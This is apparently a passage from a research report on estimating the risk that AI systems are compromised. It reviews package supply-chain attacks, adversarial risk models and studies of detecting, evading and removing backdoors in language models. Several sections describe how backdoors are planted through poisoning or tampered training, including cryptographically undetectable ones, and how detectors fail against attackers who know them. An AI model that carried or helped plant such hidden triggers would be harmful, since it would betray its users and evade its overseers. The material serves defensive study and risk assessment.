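The study checked three projects for the conditions an attack needs. It gives no probabilities because it didn't measure how often those conditions occur across companies or how an attack spreads between them. Its stages still help identify what companies share. A flaw in a common package affects all of its users at the first stage, but the later stages depend on how each company uses the package. If, for illustration, 5% of users meet all four conditions, a flaw in a package used by 1,000 companies exposes about 50 of them. Malicious code in a release may not need the last two stages. The October version of LiteLLM ran whenever Python started, so companies were exposed just by having it installed.

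### Small packages with many dependents

In *Hidden Amplifiers*, Podder, Gonzalez Arellano and Ray (2026) looked for packages whose compromise could reach an unusually large number of programs. They examined 50 packages, 35 from npm (the main index for JavaScript) and 15 from PyPI, and used a Google database to count the packages that depend on each one, directly or indirectly. They called a package a hidden amplifier if it had fewer than 50 functions and more than 50,000 dependents. Twelve of the 50 qualified. The most extreme, `inherits`, has 23 lines of code, three functions and about 1.19 million dependents.

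The 24% share is not an estimate for packages in general, because Podder and colleagues chose from the most widely used packages on each index. They also chose both thresholds themselves. They measured the number of dependents, which limits how far a compromise could spread, but not how likely anyone is to compromise these packages.

The study's risk score for each function combines the two considerations. It multiplies a measure of the code's complexity and position within the package by the logarithm of the number of dependents. The logarithm greatly reduces the effect of popularity. The package `inherits` has about 20 times as many dependents as the package `fresh`, but a function in `inherits` would score only 27% higher than one in `fresh` with the same complexity and position. If the same share of each package's dependents were affected, the expected number of victims would be about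 20 times as high for `inherits`. The score can therefore be used to rank code for inspection, but not as a probability or an estimate of total harm.

As a test, Podder and colleagues took ten programs with known vulnerabilities among their dependencies and ranked the functions in those dependencies. They counted how many of the highest-ranked functions belonged to a vulnerable package.

| Ranking based on | Share of top 3 | Share of top 5 | Share of top 10 |
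|---|---|---|---|
| Code and dependents | 43% | 44% | 38% |
| Code only | 50% | 44% | 42% |
| Dependents only | 20% | 20% | 23% |

Adding the number of dependents did not improve the ranking, and made it slightly worse in two of the three comparisons. Podder and colleagues defend the combined score by saying that it can compare functions in different packages and the code-only score can't. But they report that 24.5% of functions change rank between the two scores. All functions in a package have the same number of dependents, so adding that number can't reorder them within the package. The changes must come from comparisons between packages, so the code-only score can make those comparisons too.

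Podder and colleagues' other evidence is a single package, ms, in which researchers found a vulnerability years ago. They calculate that their method would have flagged it beforehand. They had no count of its dependents from that time, so they scaled down today's 829,914 by the growth of npm and got about 73,000. Because ms was chosen for its known flaw, it can't show how many other flagged packages turned out to be safe. The dependent counts are still useful for choosing which packages to treat as common causes, especially together with an earlier finding they cite that a single npm maintainer's account can affect up to a million packages.

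### A simulated attack on an AI vendor

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) goes furthest in modelling a shared supplier. Its model, CFC-Prop, simulates what happens after an attacker compromises a company that supplies AI services to banks. It has 60 invented vendors and 220 invented banks, with 2,476 links between vendors and banks and 1,400 loans or other exposures between banks. The average bank uses about 11 vendors, and the largest vendor serves 194 banks.

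Each run starts with one compromised vendor and covers about a month. On each simulated day, a compromised vendor has a 10% chance of spreading the compromise to each vendor that shares a customer with it, and an 18% chance of recovering. It may also disrupt its customers' operations, especially at banks that depend heavily on AI. Badly disrupted banks pass losses to the banks exposed to them, and a bank defaults if its losses are too large for its capital. The table gives averages from the simulations.

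| Vendors compromised at the start | Banks disrupted at the peak | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| One of low importance | 12 | almost none |
| Ten of low importance | about 27 | almost none |
| One of medium importance | 71 | $194 billion |
| One of the most important | 128 | $1.6 trillion |
| The same, with patches taking twice as long | 152 | $2.3 trillion |
| Two of the most important | 187 | $3.0 trillion |

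In Leytes's simulation, one important vendor did far more damage than ten unimportant ones. This is plausible, but it largely follows from how Leytes built the network, in which a few vendors serve most of the banks. Leytes also warns that none of the numbers is a forecast for a real institution. A second model, built to identify the most dangerous vendors in advance, did slightly better than standard methods. However, its training and test data both came from the simulator, which Leytes acknowledges makes the result look better than it should.

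The most important assumption is the 10% daily chance of spread between vendors. The average vendor shares customers with about 41 others and takes 5.6 days (1 / 0.18) to recover, so at the start of an outbreak a compromised vendor would pass the compromise to about 0.10 × 41 × 5.6 = 23 others. This is why an attack on one important vendor compromises 43 of the 60 vendors at its peak. No measurement supports the 10%, and Leytes notes that real attackers move between vendors through shared code and login systems as well as shared customers.

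If the daily chance were below about 0.44% (0.18 / 41), each compromised vendor would pass the attack to fewer than one other on average, and most outbreaks would soon die out. Leytes varies the speed of patching, the number of links between banks and the rate at which customers withdraw money, but not the daily chance. Some of the damage would remain even without any spread between vendors, because the largest vendor serves 194 banks directly. The simulations don't separate this damage from the rest.

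CFC-Prop's results are also conditional on a successful attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest vendor had a 1% chance of being compromised each year. The expected number of banks disrupted through it would be 1.28 a year (0.01 × 128). That average would be a poor guide for a regulator, since no banks would be disrupted this way in 99 years out of 100.

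## Can a deliberate attacker be given fixed probabilities?

Engineers developed the beta-factor model for equipment that fails by accident. Accidental failures aren't timed for when a backup is out for repair, but an attacker may well wait until a defense is down. A model that gives each route a fixed chance of attack treats attacks as if they were accidents. How much this matters depends on what the estimate is for.

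### One improvement, five attackers

Suppose an attacker can get into the example system by tampering with a software package, which succeeds 30% of the time, or by poisoning the data, which succeeds 25% of the time. If we model attackers as trying each route half the time, an attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 27.5%. The company then secures its packages, which cuts the 30% to 5%. The modelled probability drops to 15%, so the risk seems to have fallen by almost half.

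An attacker who always picks the better route would have succeeded 30% of the time before the improvement. Afterwards this attacker switches to the data and succeeds 25% of the time, so the risk has fallen by only a sixth. Other attackers would give other answers:

| Attacker's behaviour | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Tries each route half the time | 27.5% | 15% |
| Always picks the better route | 30% | 25% |
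| Always attacks the packages, out of habit | 30% | 5% |
| Tries both routes, with independent results | 47.5% | 28.8% |
| Attacks only if the chance of success is above 27% | 30% | 0% |

Until the company changed its defences, the fixed model was nearly right about the attacker who picks the better route. A fixed split is therefore less of a problem when forecasting with unchanged defences than when comparing possible defences. It can also understate the benefit of an improvement, as the last row shows, because the improvement may deter an attacker from trying at all.

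The company could instead have lowered the chance of success on both routes to 15%. The fixed model again gives 15%, so the two plans are equally good under that model. But an attacker who picks the better route has a 15% chance of success under the second plan, compared with 25% under the first.

### Cox's critique

The best-known version of this objection comes from the study of terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security began ranking targets with the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence". Threat is the probability of an attack, and vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds. Together they correspond to the chain of attempt, entry and effect, so objections to them also apply to estimates of compromise.

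*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) lists several faults in the formula. The formula leaves out correlations among its factors, and its inputs are subjective and ambiguous. The risks it gives for separate targets can't be added to get a total, and its scores don't show how best to divide a budget. Cox also argues that assigning probabilities directly to an intelligent opponent's actions can give mistaken estimates, because it leaves out how the opponent pursues a goal and adapts to new information.

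Multiplying the average chance of an attempt by the average vulnerability gives the wrong answer when the two are correlated. Suppose that half of all companies have weak defences, which attackers get past 50% of the time, and half have strong ones, which attackers get past 10% of the time. Attackers try 20% of the weak companies each year and none of the strong ones. The average chance of an attempt is 10% and the average vulnerability is 30%, so multiplying them gives 3%, but attackers actually compromise 5% of companies each year (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). The chain of conditional probabilities gives the right answer only if the analyst measures vulnerability among the companies that attackers choose, where it is 50%.

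### What the attacker can find out

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, extend the argument to what attackers learn from the analysis itself. A published ranking of likely attacks becomes wrong if attackers see it and avoid the attacks at the top, but becomes right if they choose the top one, regardless of how the analysts produced the ranking.

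Their main example works even if the attacker sees no ranking. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can spend the whole budget on one plan and cut its deaths to 100,000, or divide the budget and cut the deaths from each plan to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts plan B, so the defender spends the whole budget on B. But if the attacker can first find out whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that the attacker learns it would fail and turns to A. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000), while dividing the budget saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000).

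Brown and Cox also claim that the defender is safest when the attacker can research both plans, because the attacker then sometimes gives up. Research does reduce the number of attempts, but on their own numbers it makes the attacker more likely to succeed. An attacker who knows nothing picks B and succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker who knows the result of each plan in advance succeeds whenever at least one would work, which is 72% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.4).

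A second example shows how past success rates can mislead. In these invented records, a defender who saw only the last row would strengthen the defences against attack A:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B is easier for both groups. Its combined success rate is lower only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts at it. If every attacker switched to attack B, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%. An analyst who compares success rates for package takeovers and data poisoning could likewise misjudge which is easier if skilled attackers favour one of them.

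### Replies to the critique

Barry Ezell and colleagues, whose 2010 article Brown and Cox were answering, hold that every probability, whether of an attack or an earthquake, is conditional on what the analyst knows. They consider expected losses a useful first indicator of risk. Ezell later objected that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work at full scale. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) took a middle position. It called defining risk as "a function of" threat, vulnerability and consequences a "philosophically suitable framework". That definition doesn't require analysts to multiply the three.

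In a rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answer that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that a small example is enough to disprove a general claim. Both points are fair, but their first example also gives plan B a 60% chance and plan A a 40% chance once the attacker's research is part of the model, and these are valid probabilities. They have refuted only the practice of fixing such numbers before asking what the attacker wants, can learn and will see. Where the attacker's information is unknown, they recommend listing all the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss.

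### Game-theoretic models

Cox instead prefers a two-level optimisation. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence for which that response does the least damage. In the two-route example, this favours lowering both routes to 15%.

If the attacker can't see the defender's choice, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve by changing its own. Suppose the company can closely watch only one route each day, and watching a route cuts its success rate to 5%. If the company watches the packages with probability x, the two routes succeed with probability

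packages: 0.05x + 0.30(1 − x)

data: 0.25x + 0.05(1 − x)

The company's best x makes these equal, since otherwise the attacker would choose the higher one. This gives x = 5/9 and a 16.1% chance of success by either route. The same reasoning from the attacker's side gives a 4/9 chance of attacking the packages. So the game produces a probability for each route, but this probability is an output of the calculation and changes whenever the defences do.

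This solution assumes that the attacker cares only about success and that both routes require the same resources. It also assumes that each side knows the other's options and payoffs, and knows that the other side has the same knowledge. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, consider this common knowledge unrealistic in security, where opponents hide their intentions. They add that people often don't behave as game theory predicts, and that game-theoretic solutions tend to be pessimistic and expensive because they assume the most damaging attack.

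A Bayesian game relaxes the assumption by letting each player have a private type, such as thief or spy, but the probabilities of the types must still be common knowledge. In *A Game-Theoretical Self-Adaptation Framework for Securing Software-Intensive Systems*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) treat each component of a system as a player whose type is either compromised or not. Their earlier version needed each component's probability of compromise as an input, which they acknowledge is difficult to obtain in practice. The new version predicts it from the system's running data. Such a game helps a company respond to an attack, but somebody has to estimate the probability of compromise separately.

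*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) takes a cautious approach. It lists possible types of attacker, assumes they know the system's design, and uses the highest risk that any of them could create with its best response to that design. If the list included all five attackers in the first table, the risk would fall from 47.5% to 28.8%. The lower figure is a safe upper limit for those five attackers, but it isn't an estimate of what will happen.

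### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis still treats the attacker as someone who chooses, but analyses the problem only from the defender's point of view. The analyst puts a probability distribution on the attacker's unknown goals, costs and beliefs, draws sets of values from it by Monte Carlo sampling, and computes the best attack for each set. The probability of a given attack is the share of draws in which it is the best one. The analyst repeats the procedure for each possible defence.

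Suppose a successful attack on the example system is worth $1 million to an attacker, and the company thinks the cost of trying is equally likely to be anything from zero to $400,000. Before the packages are secured, an attempt has a 30% chance of success, so it pays if it costs less than $300,000 (0.30 × $1 million). The chance of an attempt is therefore 75%, and the chance of a compromise is 0.75 × 0.30 = 22.5%. Securing the packages lowers the chance of success to 25%, so an attempt pays only if it costs less than $250,000. This reduces the chance of an attempt to 62.5% and the chance of a compromise to 0.625 × 0.25 = 15.6%.

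If the cost could be as high as $4 million, the chance of compromise would be 2.25% before the improvement and 1.56% after. The risk is ten times lower, but the improvement still removes 31% of it. In this example, the company can judge the defence fairly well without knowing how likely an attack is.

The analyst may also be unsure how the attacker makes decisions. If the analyst gives equal weight to an attacker who picks the better route and one who attacks the packages out of habit, the chance of success falls from 30% to 15%. Banks and colleagues call this "concept uncertainty" and distinguish it from uncertainty about the attacker's goals and beliefs and from chance in the outcome. An attacker who is guessing what the defender will do is harder to model, because the defender must then guess the attacker's guess. Banks and colleagues suggest stopping this chain of guesses when there is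 no more information to go on.

Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, apply the method to a Spanish document-management company with 90 computers. They use a fixed annual rate of about 2% for fire, based on records of 147 fires over five years in one city's industrial buildings. They also treat computer viruses as random, since most viruses spread to whatever they can reach. They model the attacker's decisions for only one threat, a competitor who might flood the company's website with traffic to win its customers. The competitor sees the defences, chooses how many attacks to launch, from zero to 30, and weighs the gain in market share against the costs and a 0.2% chance of being caught.

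This division also suits AI systems. Malware published under misspelled package names resembles the viruses, so it is reasonable to estimate its rate from past counts, but someone who wants to put a backdoor in one company's model resembles the competitor.

| Method | Attacker's goals and costs | Attacker's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | Not modelled | Not modelled |
| Game with common knowledge | Known exactly | Both sides know the game |
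| Bayesian game | One of several types | Both sides agree on the chance of each type |
| Worst case | Any type on a list | The attacker knows the design |
| Adversarial risk analysis | The defender's probability distribution | The defender's probability distribution |

According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), a two-player problem needs one such distribution in adversarial risk analysis and two in a Bayesian game. A five-player problem needs four and 20, respectively. Banks and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same answer when the attacker sees the defences first. Adversarial risk analysis is probably the best choice for a single company, since the company and the attacker don't have to agree on anything. Brown and Cox's objection still applies, however, because the analyst can include the possibility that the attacker has learned something only if the analyst has thought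 of it.

### Do attackers bother with the learning algorithm?

An attacker who weighs the money and effort each attack requires may never attack the model's training. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that most companies face little danger from attacks on machine learning because cheaper, easier attacks achieve the same result. For instance, someone who wants to falsify a cancer diagnosis can edit the patient's record more easily than they can craft a scan that the model misclassifies.

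They compare an ordinary model with a hardened one on which attacks have no effect. If attacks make up a share p of all predictions, every attack on the ordinary model works, and all errors are equally harmful, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than p times the ordinary model's accuracy. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of predictions are attacked, the hardened model must be more than 94.05% accurate, before counting its higher training cost. For poisoning, they estimate that p is roughly zero, based on their own judgement and a review of eight cases presented as real-world attacks.

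This p is not the probability that the model is compromised. An attacker might use a backdoor in only one prediction out of a million, which would make p tiny even though the model is certainly compromised.

Most evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports Raff and colleagues' view of what attackers do. Both LiteLLM attacks relied on stolen credentials, the real-world malware that Ali and Case found was ordinary code, and the claim about DeepSeek R1 is weak. But these records leave out any undetected backdoors.

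Newer experiments weaken Raff and colleagues' argument that an attacker who must alter a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere, because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to create a backdoor. But that backdoor produces gibberish, which gains an attacker very little, and the far more valuable one in AI agents needed many more documents. Raff and colleagues also recommend signing each training example and its label so that later changes show up, but they recognise that this gives no protection against a stranger who edits a web page before anyone collects it.

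For a company like the one in the example, a low chance of deliberate poisoning still seems right. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build on. They also expect attacks on machine learning to become more likely for everyone else, because these attacks will eventually take the least effort if companies improve only their ordinary security. The attacker in the two-route example turned to the data for the same reason.

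### Attack rates that change

Even a good estimate of attackers' choices goes out of date. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that attackers constantly adapt to new defences, which quickly makes models built on past data obsolete. Attackers' tools also change, and software that automates part of an attack lowers its cost. Their motives change too. For example, stealing access to AI models became worthwhile only once that access was expensive.

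The simplest remedy is to give each year its own rate. If the chance of compromise is 1% this year and doubles annually, the chance over three years is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 = 6.9%, compared with 3.0% if it stays at 1% a year.

An analyst can estimate a changing rate from counts by giving older years less weight. Suppose that 1,000 similar companies suffered 2, 2, 3, 6 and 12 compromises in five successive years.

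| Method | Estimated annual rate |
|---|---|
| All five years count equally | 0.50% |
| Each year counts half as much as the next | 0.83% |
| Only the latest year counts | 1.2% |
| The recent doubling continues next year | 2.4% |

Discounting old data makes the estimate respond faster but bases it on less evidence. The 12 cases in the latest year could easily have been eight or 16 by chance. There are only two or three cases of tampered training runs in all, so there is almost no old data to discount.

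Another approach is to treat the rate as uncertain and let it drift at random. If a 1% rate is equally likely to double or halve each year, after three years it could be as low as 0.125% or as high as 8%. Its average is 1.95%, because doublings add more than halvings take away. An analyst who expects drift but can't tell its direction should use both a higher average and a wider range for later years.

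None of these methods predicts sudden changes. Brown and Cox's rejoinder quotes an evaluation of a US system for predicting political crises. In that evaluation, simple models based largely on past values came close to the 80% accuracy target by predicting that things would stay the same, so they missed every new conflict. A model of attack rates could also look accurate for years by predicting no change.

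Tying the rate to its causes can give earlier warning. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the estimates depend on AI models' scores on tests of hacking skill. The paper calculates losses for attackers with the best AI available at the time and for attackers whose AI has reached the top of those tests. When a stronger model appears, an analyst can enter its score at once instead of waiting for a year of incidents, though the link between score and success rests on expert judgement.

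A rising rate on one route may also mean only that attackers have switched from another. If 100 attackers a year target packages and all switch to data when companies secure their packages, separate rates for the two routes would look like one threat ending and another starting. Estimating the number of attackers separately from their choice of route avoids this mistake and lets the model predict the switch before it appears in the counts.

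## How far does a clean test lower the estimate?

A company about to install a finished model can test it for backdoors, and the result should change its estimate of the probability that the model has one. The size of the change depends on how often the test misses a backdoor and how often it flags a clean model. Researchers have measured both rates, but mostly on small models and a few kinds of backdoor.

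### Bayes' rule for a test

The prior is the probability of a backdoor before the test, and the posterior is the probability after the company has seen the result. A test's sensitivity is the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean models it flags.

Suppose the example system's model has a 2% prior probability of having a backdoor, and a test has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of 10,000 such models, 200 have a backdoor, and the test flags 120 of them and misses 80. Of the 9,800 clean models, it flags 490 and passes 9,310. So 9,390 models pass, and 80 of these have a backdoor, which gives a posterior of 0.85%. Of the 610 flagged models, 120 have a backdoor, or about 20%.

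The general rule comes from writing the probability that a model both has a backdoor and passes the test in two ways:

P(pass) × P(backdoor given pass) = P(backdoor) × P(pass given backdoor)

Write p for the prior, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate. Dividing both sides by P(pass), which includes the backdoored models that pass and the clean ones that pass, gives Bayes' rule for a clean result:

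P(backdoor given pass) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The same steps for an alarm give

P(backdoor given alarm) = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

The table keeps the prior at 2% and the false-alarm rate at 5%.

| Sensitivity | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result | Chance of a backdoor after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 60% | 0.85% | 20% |
| 90% | 0.21% | 27% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 29% |

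With a sensitivity of 10%, a clean result lowers the estimate only from 2% to 1.9%. The false-alarm rate has little effect on the estimate after a clean result but a large effect after an alarm. If the test with 60% sensitivity had a false-alarm rate of 0.5% instead of 5%, the estimate after a clean result would still be about 0.8%, but the probability of a backdoor after an alarm would rise from 20% to 71%.

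Sensitivity also depends on the attacker. Suppose that the test catches 90% of one kind of backdoor and none of another, and that each kind makes up half of all backdoors. The average sensitivity is 45%, and a clean result leaves a 1.2% chance of a backdoor. Of the 200 backdoored models, 110 pass, and 100 of those have the kind of backdoor that the test never catches.

### Measured detection rates

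The largest early attempt to measure these rates was TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models that the teams had not seen. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), detectors that did well in one round often did badly on models from another. In one round on language models, the four best detectors separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly, but when the evaluators tried them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, the worst of the four did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, though, the same kind of change made little difference. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) found that detectors that did well on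 a standard benchmark did worse when the researchers changed the settings used to train the backdoor.

Microsoft's scanner is among the best-tested of the newer detectors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it uses models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner has a model generate text under 510 settings, collects the strings that keep recurring, and adds the most suspicious ones to ordinary questions. If one of them changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model. It doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance.

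Other detectors examine a model's weights without running it. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for each of three model families. Each detector was trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned fine-tuning adapters, using 20 measurements of each adapter's weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) compared a suspect model with the model it was fine-tuned from and with a few clean versions, looking for a word to which the suspect's changed weights respond unusually strongly.

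| Detector | Models tested | Backdoors found | Clean models flagged | Familiar kind of backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 that produce a fixed phrase; 5 of 6 that write insecure code | 0 of 13 | No training examples, but scoring rules chosen for these two behaviours |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Adapters for three models of 2–3 billion parameters | 150 of 150 | 0 of 150 | Yes, the same two triggers as in the detector's training |
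| Khilar | Two small models | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, after a correction (2 of 6 before) | New triggers, same behaviour |

The 45 models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned themselves had only two triggers and two behaviours, so the 36 of 41 is mostly a result about one backdoor in many models. The perfect score on adapters is weak evidence that the method would detect a third trigger. Khilar's test was harder in this respect, because Khilar fixed the method in writing before creating the triggers. But Khilar also tested the method against attackers who knew how it worked, and its sensitivity to some of them was zero, even though their hidden backdoors were as effective as before.

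The samples of clean models are also small. If the true false-alarm rate of Microsoft's scanner were 21%, it would still flag none of 13 clean models about one time in 20. If a model has a 2% prior probability of a backdoor and the scanner's sensitivity is 88%, an alarm would raise that probability to 64% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only to 8% with a rate of 21%. This scanner's alarm comes with a suspected trigger, so the company can test how the model responds to it.

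Other researchers may not be able to reproduce a detector's published detection rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier detectors on their own models and got lower rates than the original papers reported. One detector, ICLScan, found 33% of the backdoors in one family of 12 models and 42% in another, even though the researchers had given it the exact phrase that the backdoor produced.

Microsoft's scanner looks for fixed triggers, but a backdoor can respond to a subject or a tone instead. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Microsoft's scanner relies on a backdoored model having memorised the poisoned examples, and they found only weak evidence of this in a model with one of their backdoors. Their method trains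 a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. It ranked prompts related to the hidden behaviour much higher than chance would in models from several families, including some models that other people had backdoored.

That is encouraging, because the method had no examples of the backdoors. But it produces a list of suspicious prompts for a person to read and doesn't classify the model as clean or compromised, so it has no sensitivity or false-alarm rate to put into Bayes' rule. It also depends on the prompts tested including something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of prompts and deliberately included a few related to the backdoors, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

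Some published figures describe tests on individual prompts or answers, not whole models. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms, all on one model with a known backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separates prompts with a trigger from those without almost perfectly, but the trigger was already known. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) set a target false-alarm rate of 5% and measured 5.2% to 7.6% on clean models. That may be acceptable for screening a user's prompts one at a time, but if a company tried 100 prompts and rejected the model after any alarm, it would reject 99.4% of clean models, assuming a 5% rate and independent errors (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

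There is hardly any evidence on how well backdoor scans work on large models. Khilar cites a detector that distinguished backdoored from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, where guessing would score 0.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Microsoft's scanner as a valuable layer of protection but concludes that it can't certify a large frontier model. An assessor who scans such a model for an unknown kind of backdoor therefore has no measured sensitivity to use. It would be sensible to try both 10% and 88%. Assuming no false alarms, a clean result would lower the original 2% estimate to 1.8% if the sensitivity is 10%, and to 0.2% if it is 88%.

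### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors can't solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who trains a model can give it a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

Their definition fits neatly into Bayes' rule. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

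|P(alarm given backdoor) − P(alarm given clean)| is negligible

For any efficient test, the sensitivity equals the false-alarm rate, apart from a negligible difference. If both rates are 5%, a 2% prior stays at 2% whether the test gives a clean result or an alarm. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. A difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of that parameter. A test with unlimited computing time could still succeed.

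The conditions depend on what the tester can see. If the tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs, the result covers any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). It assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The attacker builds a digital signature check into the model, and a slightly altered input carrying a valid signature triggers the backdoor. Without the attacker's secret key, finding such an input is as hard as forging a signature. But someone who could read the model's weights might notice the check.

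A stronger result holds even if the tester sees all the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. It applies to two methods of training networks with a single hidden layer, random Fourier features and random ReLU networks. The hidden layer's weights are random, and the attacker draws them from a distribution with a secret pattern but otherwise follows the training procedure. For random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers. For random ReLU networks, it assumes that sparse PCA, which is roughly the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data, is hard.

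Both results require an attacker who builds or trains the model, so they don't show that someone could plant an undetectable backdoor by editing web pages. They also don't show that today's language models contain such backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues call the stronger result a proof of concept, and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive the further training that most networks go through.

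*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the limit to deep networks and to testers with unlimited computing power. The result requires three conditions. The network's first layer must be a fixed table of random numbers, drawn from a bell curve, that compresses the input. In the remaining layers, taken together, small changes in the input can't cause very large changes in the output, and large changes in the input can't cause very small changes in the output. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. The backdoor lets the attacker turn any input into a very different one that gives almost the same output, for example to make the model mistake one thing for another. Such pairs of inputs also exist in clean networks of this type, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently without a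 backdoor.

Here a test's sensitivity can exceed its false-alarm rate by only a small amount, which shrinks as the first layer compresses the input more. For example, if the limit were 10 percentage points, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate could have a sensitivity of at most 15%, and a clean result would lower a 2% prior to 1.8% at best. Bogdanov and colleagues add that earlier researchers extended the 2022 results to some language models, but that the method is far from practical.

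The theory is more favourable to defenders when a backdoor is planted by poisoning. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, meaning the responses that the examples teach. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by the same training. If the trigger's rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way.

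Kaneko's argument concerns working out a trigger's rule when the defender has examples with and without the trigger, so it does not provide a test for an unknown backdoor. It does suggest that cryptographic hiding is mainly a risk when somebody has tampered with the training process or the model file, and less of a risk when an outsider has poisoned the data.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

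A company can also try to remove any backdoor without first finding out whether there is one. The 2022 paper suggests running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. This protects against backdoors that need only a small change to the input, if the right answers change smoothly from one input to the next. The company has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes could be, because too little noise leaves the backdoor working and too much makes the model less accurate.

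*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses an older idea from computer science, in which a program corrects its own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, then uses it again to add the two results. Whatever x and y are, the program works on random-looking inputs, so nobody can arrange for it to fail on a particular sum. All three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³) if their errors are independent. If the user repeats the procedure 101 times with new random numbers, the most common answer is right about 99% of the time.

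The same approach can provably remove even undetectable backdoors from some models, using only the models' answers. The model must be accurate on average, and the right answers must have a suitable mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, or to a yes-or-no rule that depends on only a few of them. This structure is a property of the task, so an attacker can't alter it by changing the model. But there is no obvious way to divide a request for an essay or a computer program into random requests whose answers combine into the right one, and the 2024 paper describes its results as preliminary.

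Experiments on language models have had some success without such guarantees. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that one version of its method cut the success rate of several kinds of trigger from 95–99% to under 1%, with little loss in text quality. Another version left a success rate of 1–4% and made the text noticeably worse. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be sure that nothing remains.

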